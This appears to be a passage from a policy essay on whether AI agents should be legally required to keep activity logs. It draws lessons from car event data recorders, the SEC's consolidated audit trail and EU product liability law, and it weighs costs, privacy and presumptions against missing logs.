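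Many of the 8% that lacked recorders were expensive cars, which tend to get new safety technology first. NHTSA had also just investigated complaints that Toyotas were accelerating on their own, and had found recorder data on speed, accelerator and brakes very valuable alongside the physical evidence. An investigator who suspects a fault in one model needs data from that model, no matter how many other cars have recorders.

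NHTSA was wrong about the 8%. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Event Data Recorders* (2019) withdrew the proposal, reporting that 99.6% of new light vehicles in model year 2017 had an EDR that met the standard. The figure for model year 2021 was 99.5%. A mandate would have added very few recorders, and NHTSA decided it no longer justified the agency's limited resources. Jason Levine of the Center for Auto Safety, quoted by Insurance Journal (2019), objected that each new generation of safety technology made uniform crash data more necessary.

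Levine's objection was about what recorders contain, and the market did much worse on that. According to NHTSA, most EDRs in 2024 still saved only the legal minimum of five seconds of pre-crash data, although many newer ones took readings more often than the law required. It took an act of Congress and a new rule to extend the recording period to 20 seconds.

EU legislators started from similar figures but reached the opposite decision and made recorders compulsory. ETSC's *New study makes case for black boxes in cars, vans and lorries* (2014) describes research for the European Commission that found recorders in almost all new European cars, with most of the recorders meeting the American specification. Because recorders are compulsory in the EU, a carmaker there can't respond to a stricter rule by leaving them out.

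For AI agents, this suggests that the case for a mandate depends on what logs record rather than on how many agents have them. Logging may well become almost universal without a mandate. But even if 99% of agents had a log, investigators might still be unable to tell what the scaffold had cut from the input or what a human approver had seen.

The American experience is weaker evidence that companies would build *good* recorders for agents unprompted. Carmakers could often put the EDR in the airbag's control unit, and most of the data was already passing through the car's computers. The EDR saved a few seconds of speed and braking data, whereas an agent's recorder might save customers' emails and the company's own confidential instructions. Carmakers had also worked under a federal standard since 2006 and faced a proposed mandate from 2012, so nobody knows how many would have fitted recorders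 without that pressure.

### How much would a mandate cost?

In 2012, NHTSA estimated that adding an EDR would cost $20 per vehicle, or $26.4 million for the 1.32 million vehicles a year that lacked one. Upgrading recorders proved harder to price. In 2022 NHTSA put the extra memory for a 20-second recording at $0.003 per vehicle, about a third of a cent, and expected no other hardware changes. After carmakers objected, it raised its estimate for the whole upgrade to between $0.87 and $2.20. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, had a much higher figure for the first year:

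- **Development and testing:** 17 manufacturers × $8.4 million = $142.8 million
- **Recorders:** 16.4 million vehicles × $5.40 = about $88.6 million
- **Total:** about $231.4 million

The two sides disagree less than these figures suggest. NHTSA explains that its $0.87 is the industry's own development cost spread over ten years of sales. The main dispute is over hardware costs, and even $5.40 is tiny compared with the price of a new car. NHTSA has no comparable figure for the benefits because it found no easy way to estimate how much safer the stored data make vehicles.

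Timing also affects the cost. NHTSA expects the delay it granted in 2026 to save the industry between $35.5 million and $89.8 million, mainly because manufacturers can change the recorder when they redesign a model anyway. Developers update AI software far more often than carmakers redesign cars, so they should need much less time.

Storing an agent's text costs very little. A company whose agents made 1,000 long runs a day would have 1,440 GB of text after 180 days, at the 8 MB per run estimated earlier. Storing that much would cost about $29 a month, assuming a price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month. The company would spend far more on staff to secure the logs, delete them on time and answer requests for them.

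### The audit trail that cost eight times the estimate

The US market audit trail is a warning about how expensive a recording duty can become. After the flash crash, the SEC required stock exchanges to build one database that follows every order across all the markets. Brasher (2025), in *American Securities Association v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, writing for a federal appeals court, compared the SEC's estimates with the results:

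| | SEC's estimate in 2016 | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Building the database | $37.5–65 million | $518 million by the end of 2022, with work unfinished |
| Running it for a year | $36.5–55 million | Nearly $200 million by 2023 |

InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback* gives a later cost projection of more than $248 million a year. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012, but the database didn't begin operating until 2020.

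The costs led to a long fight over who should pay. The exchanges and the industry body that supervises brokers own and control the audit trail, while the brokers have only an advisory role. In 2023 the SEC approved a funding plan that let the owners pass their entire share on to the brokers, which would have given the owners little reason to economise. The appeals court struck the plan down in July 2025 because the SEC had neither justified this change nor updated its 2016 analysis. Brasher did not decide whether the audit trail itself was lawful, and Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) notes that the ruling left the audit trail's infrastructure intact.

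The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) approved a revised funding plan in March 2026, and the same trade association and trading firm went back to court. SIFMA's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026), filed on behalf of a larger industry association, supported them, as did the *Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of Congress* (Cotton, 2026). Some opponents object to the database itself as well as its cost. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Victory for liberty* describes it as one of the most intrusive surveillance programmes in finance. In April, the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) asked for comments on the whole system, including its funding. SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* proposes that the SEC run the audit trail itself and pay for it through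 its budget request to Congress.

Much of the expense probably comes from quickly collecting all the data in one place and keeping it for years. In March 2026 the SEC let the operators delete data older than three years and relaxed their processing deadlines, among other changes. RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026) reports expected savings of $50 million to $70 million a year.

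Under a mandate for AI agents, each company could keep its own log in a common format and produce it after an incident, without a central database. Investigators couldn't search every company's records at once, but this approach would avoid most of the cost of a central database and leave hackers no single store to attack. Whoever designs the recorder should also help pay for it, which the audit trail's owners could have avoided under the 2023 plan.

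### Privacy, trade secrets and early standards

More than 950 individuals commented on the 2012 proposal to mandate EDRs. Most comments raised privacy concerns, and according to NHTSA, many people seemed to believe that an EDR continuously records where they go and how they drive. NHTSA could answer that the device saves a few seconds of data around a crash and does not record location.

A regulator of AI agents couldn't give that answer, because a useful recorder must keep the full text of people's work for weeks or months. In Priya's case, two weeks passed before anyone noticed that her agent had paid the wrong account. A mandate should therefore set a maximum retention period as well as a minimum, and exempt agents that can do little damage. Sealed storage and shared keys would further reduce the risk of a leak, but only keeping no log would eliminate it.

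According to NHTSA, SAE's committee on EDRs objected even to recording 20 seconds of driving, because the longer recording would capture behaviour unrelated to the crash and could mislead investigators who lacked evidence from the scene. An AI agent's log contains much more irrelevant behaviour, and a lawyer could search months of it for one embarrassing line. Courts can limit this by ordering disclosure only of the runs relevant to the incident.

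Trade secrets call for confidentiality, as in the credit agency's case, but they don't justify keeping no log at all.

There is more evidence for the fear that a mandate would fix a format too early. Congress ordered the study of EDR recording times in December 2015, and American carmakers won't all have to record 20 seconds until September 2031 at the earliest, almost sixteen years later. Agents would change greatly in that time. A legal minimum doesn't stop anyone from recording more, and some cars from 2021 saved the status of their automatic emergency braking, which no rule required. But the five-second recordings suggest that many companies will stop at the minimum. Legislators could specify in law what investigators must be able to reconstruct, such as the full input to the model at each step, and leave the file format to a technical standard with a fixed revision date.

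### Do recorders prevent accidents?

Critics also warn that companies will keep logs to satisfy inspectors and never read them. Two road trials suggest that a recorder loses much of its value if nobody reads its logs.

The first study, *Traffic accident reduction by monitoring driver behaviour with in-car data recorders* (Wouters and Bos, 2000), covered 840 vehicles in commercial and other fleets, 270 of which had a recorder. It matched each fleet that used recorders with at least one similar fleet that didn't, and drivers received feedback on the recorded data. The vehicles had 1,836 accidents in about 3,100 vehicle-years, and the recorders reduced accidents by an estimated 20% or so. The small sample left a wide margin of error, and the effect varied between types of transport.

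A German trial published in 2003 tested the recorder alone. Heinzmann and Schade, in *Moderne Verkehrssicherheitstechnologie*, followed young men driving their own cars for 18 months, 713 with a recorder and 738 without. They found no significant reduction in accidents, damage or traffic offences. The results made the 14% reduction they had expected very unlikely, but the trial was too small to rule out a reduction of 5%.

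The European Commission's *Black boxes/ in-vehicle data recorders* attributes the 20% reduction to drivers knowing that someone could detect their offences. The German drivers also knew about their recorders, so knowing about a recorder can't be enough by itself. A fleet driver's boss may look at the data tomorrow, while a young man in his own car may expect nobody to look unless he crashes. The groups differed in other ways too, but the results fit the idea that a recorder changes behaviour when someone uses its data.

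EDRs and agents' logs mostly prevent harm indirectly, when an investigator learns something from them and a company then fixes the problem. A mandate should therefore require checks that people can use the logs. Twice a year, an inspector could pick 20 runs at random and ask the company to show what the model received, what the agent did and who approved it. Even if the company succeeded on all 20, the failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. But the exercise would require someone to read the logs, and it would quickly expose any that lack a whole category of evidence.

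### Between nothing and a full mandate

Legislators can choose from several arrangements, and can combine them:

| Option | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that apply only if there is a recorder | Anyone who fits one must meet a common minimum | A company can escape the rules by recording nothing |
| Duties scaled to risk | Only the more dangerous uses need a recorder | Someone has to predict which uses those are |
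| Conditions of insurance or purchase | An insurer or customer refuses to deal with a company that keeps no logs | The contract may do nothing for bystanders |
| Legal presumption | A company without logs may have to prove that it wasn't at fault | It has little effect unless someone is likely to sue |
| Full mandate | Every system needs a recorder | Harmless uses bear the cost and the loss of privacy |

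Scaling duties to risk has a precedent in road safety. According to the European Commission, an EU project called VERONICA recommended introducing crash recorders group by group, starting with commercial transport. That is sensible where the likely harm is easy to predict, as with a coach, whose weight stays the same. Harm is harder to predict for an office agent, which can become much more dangerous when someone gives it access to a bank account.

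Insurers and customers can act faster than legislators. Insurers already use driving data to set premiums, and a hospital could refuse to buy an AI system without a log it can read itself. A small firm like Priya's has less bargaining power and would probably have to accept the seller's standard terms. Insurers also need to know who should pay, but that doesn't require telling the rest of the industry what went wrong. Two companies can settle a claim privately, and others may then repeat the mistake.

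### A presumption against missing logs

In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission proposed combining a duty to record with a legal presumption. Its report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*, called the duty *logging by design*. Producers would have to build in a recorder if its information was typically essential to establish whether a risk of the technology had materialised. Logging would also have to be proportionate, given its cost and feasibility, the size of the risk, other ways to get the information, and the effect on other people's rights.

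If the log was missing, or the victim couldn't get reasonable access to it, a court would presume whatever the victim needed it to prove. Suppose a delivery robot hits a pedestrian, who has to show that the robot's software never sent a braking command. Without a log, the court would presume that the software hadn't sent one unless the company proved otherwise. An operator that had to pay because the producer left out the recorder could recover the money from the producer.

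The EU's new Product Liability Directive adopts part of this idea. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. The injured person must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but two articles help:

- **Article 9** lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal", once the injured person has presented enough to make the claim plausible. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.
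- **Article 10** makes the court presume a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence. The same presumption applies if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure and the injured person shows that they are likely. The company can rebut all these presumptions.

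The words "at its disposal" leave a gap, because a company that recorded nothing has nothing to disclose, and the presumption for withholding evidence probably wouldn't apply to it. The 2019 proposal would have covered that company. But if another law requires the product to have a logging function, then under the Directive's preamble, omitting it is a breach that can lead a court to presume a defect. The presumption therefore works better alongside a recording duty than as a substitute for one.

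Presumptions also work better for large claims than for small ones. In the earlier example, the recorder cost £50,000 a year and the chance of a serious failure was 5%. Suppose that having no log raises the company's chance of losing a £2 million claim from 40% to 90%:

5% × 50% × £2 million = £50,000 a year

That equals the price of the recorder. For a £200,000 claim, the same calculation gives £5,000, so the company would save money by recording nothing. A near miss gives the company no incentive to record, because nobody has a claim.

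The Directive also allows only individuals to claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property they don't use solely for work, or the destruction or corruption of data they don't use for work at all. So Priya's employer couldn't use it to recover the £4,800.

### A robotaxi, a hiring tool and an office agent

Recorders should be mandatory in robotaxis. A robotaxi can kill people who never chose to ride in it, there is no driver to interview, and investigators can't repeat the exact sequence of a crash. The UN's rules for automated driving already contain much of what a standard would need, so setting one prematurely is less of a worry here. An American EDR isn't enough, because a collision with a pedestrian may not trigger it. Commenters asked NHTSA to fix this, and an insurers' research institute suggested making automatic emergency braking a trigger, but the agency said such changes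 were outside the scope of its rule.

Robotaxi companies already log a great deal, so a mandate would matter most for how they handle the records after an incident. Cruise had a detailed log of its car dragging a woman along the road, but regulators did not learn of the dragging from the company's staff. The law should require companies to give investigators their own copy of the record within a fixed time. Insurers could refuse to cover fleets whose recorders don't work, and product liability would give manufacturers another reason to preserve the data.

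A hiring tool can treat thousands of people unfairly without any event that would trigger a recorder. It needs a continuous log, and the duty to keep one should depend on the level of risk, as it will under the EU rules that apply from December 2027. The log should have to include the version of the tool, the data it used for each applicant, the ranking it produced, and what the recruiter saw. Employers should have to keep these records until the time limit for a discrimination claim has passed. Recording the recruiter's whole working day would add little useful information and further invade privacy.

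The Product Liability Directive won't help a rejected applicant, because it doesn't cover discrimination as a form of damage, but equality law may. In *Meister v. Speech Design* (2012), a rejected applicant for a software job couldn't find out whether the company had hired someone else or by what criteria. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she had no right to this information, but that a refusal to give her any access to it could count towards a presumption of discrimination. Employers therefore have a reason to demand usable logs when they buy a hiring tool, since they may have to defend its rankings.

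General-purpose agents are the hardest case because the same software can write a birthday message and pay invoices. Recording every run would store a lot of private information to catch a rare failure. Instead, anyone who connects an agent to a tool that moves money, permanently deletes files or changes other organisations' systems could be required to run a recorder. The scaffold already holds a list of the agent's tools, so it could switch the recorder on automatically.

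This rule would cover Priya's agent. Her employer would keep the activity log, and the model's provider would keep a record of the serving conditions and model version. A volunteer who publishes a scaffold for free shouldn't have to pay for storage, but could reasonably be required to include a recording function that a business can use.

Agents without such tools could come under a rule like the American one for cars. Their makers could leave the recorder out, but if they kept a log, they would have to use the common format and tell users about it, as carmakers do in the owner's manual. Some harm would fall outside the compulsory rule, since an agent that can only search and write may still give someone dangerous medical advice. But in such cases, as with Air Canada's chatbot, a transcript of the conversation will often be enough to show the mistake.
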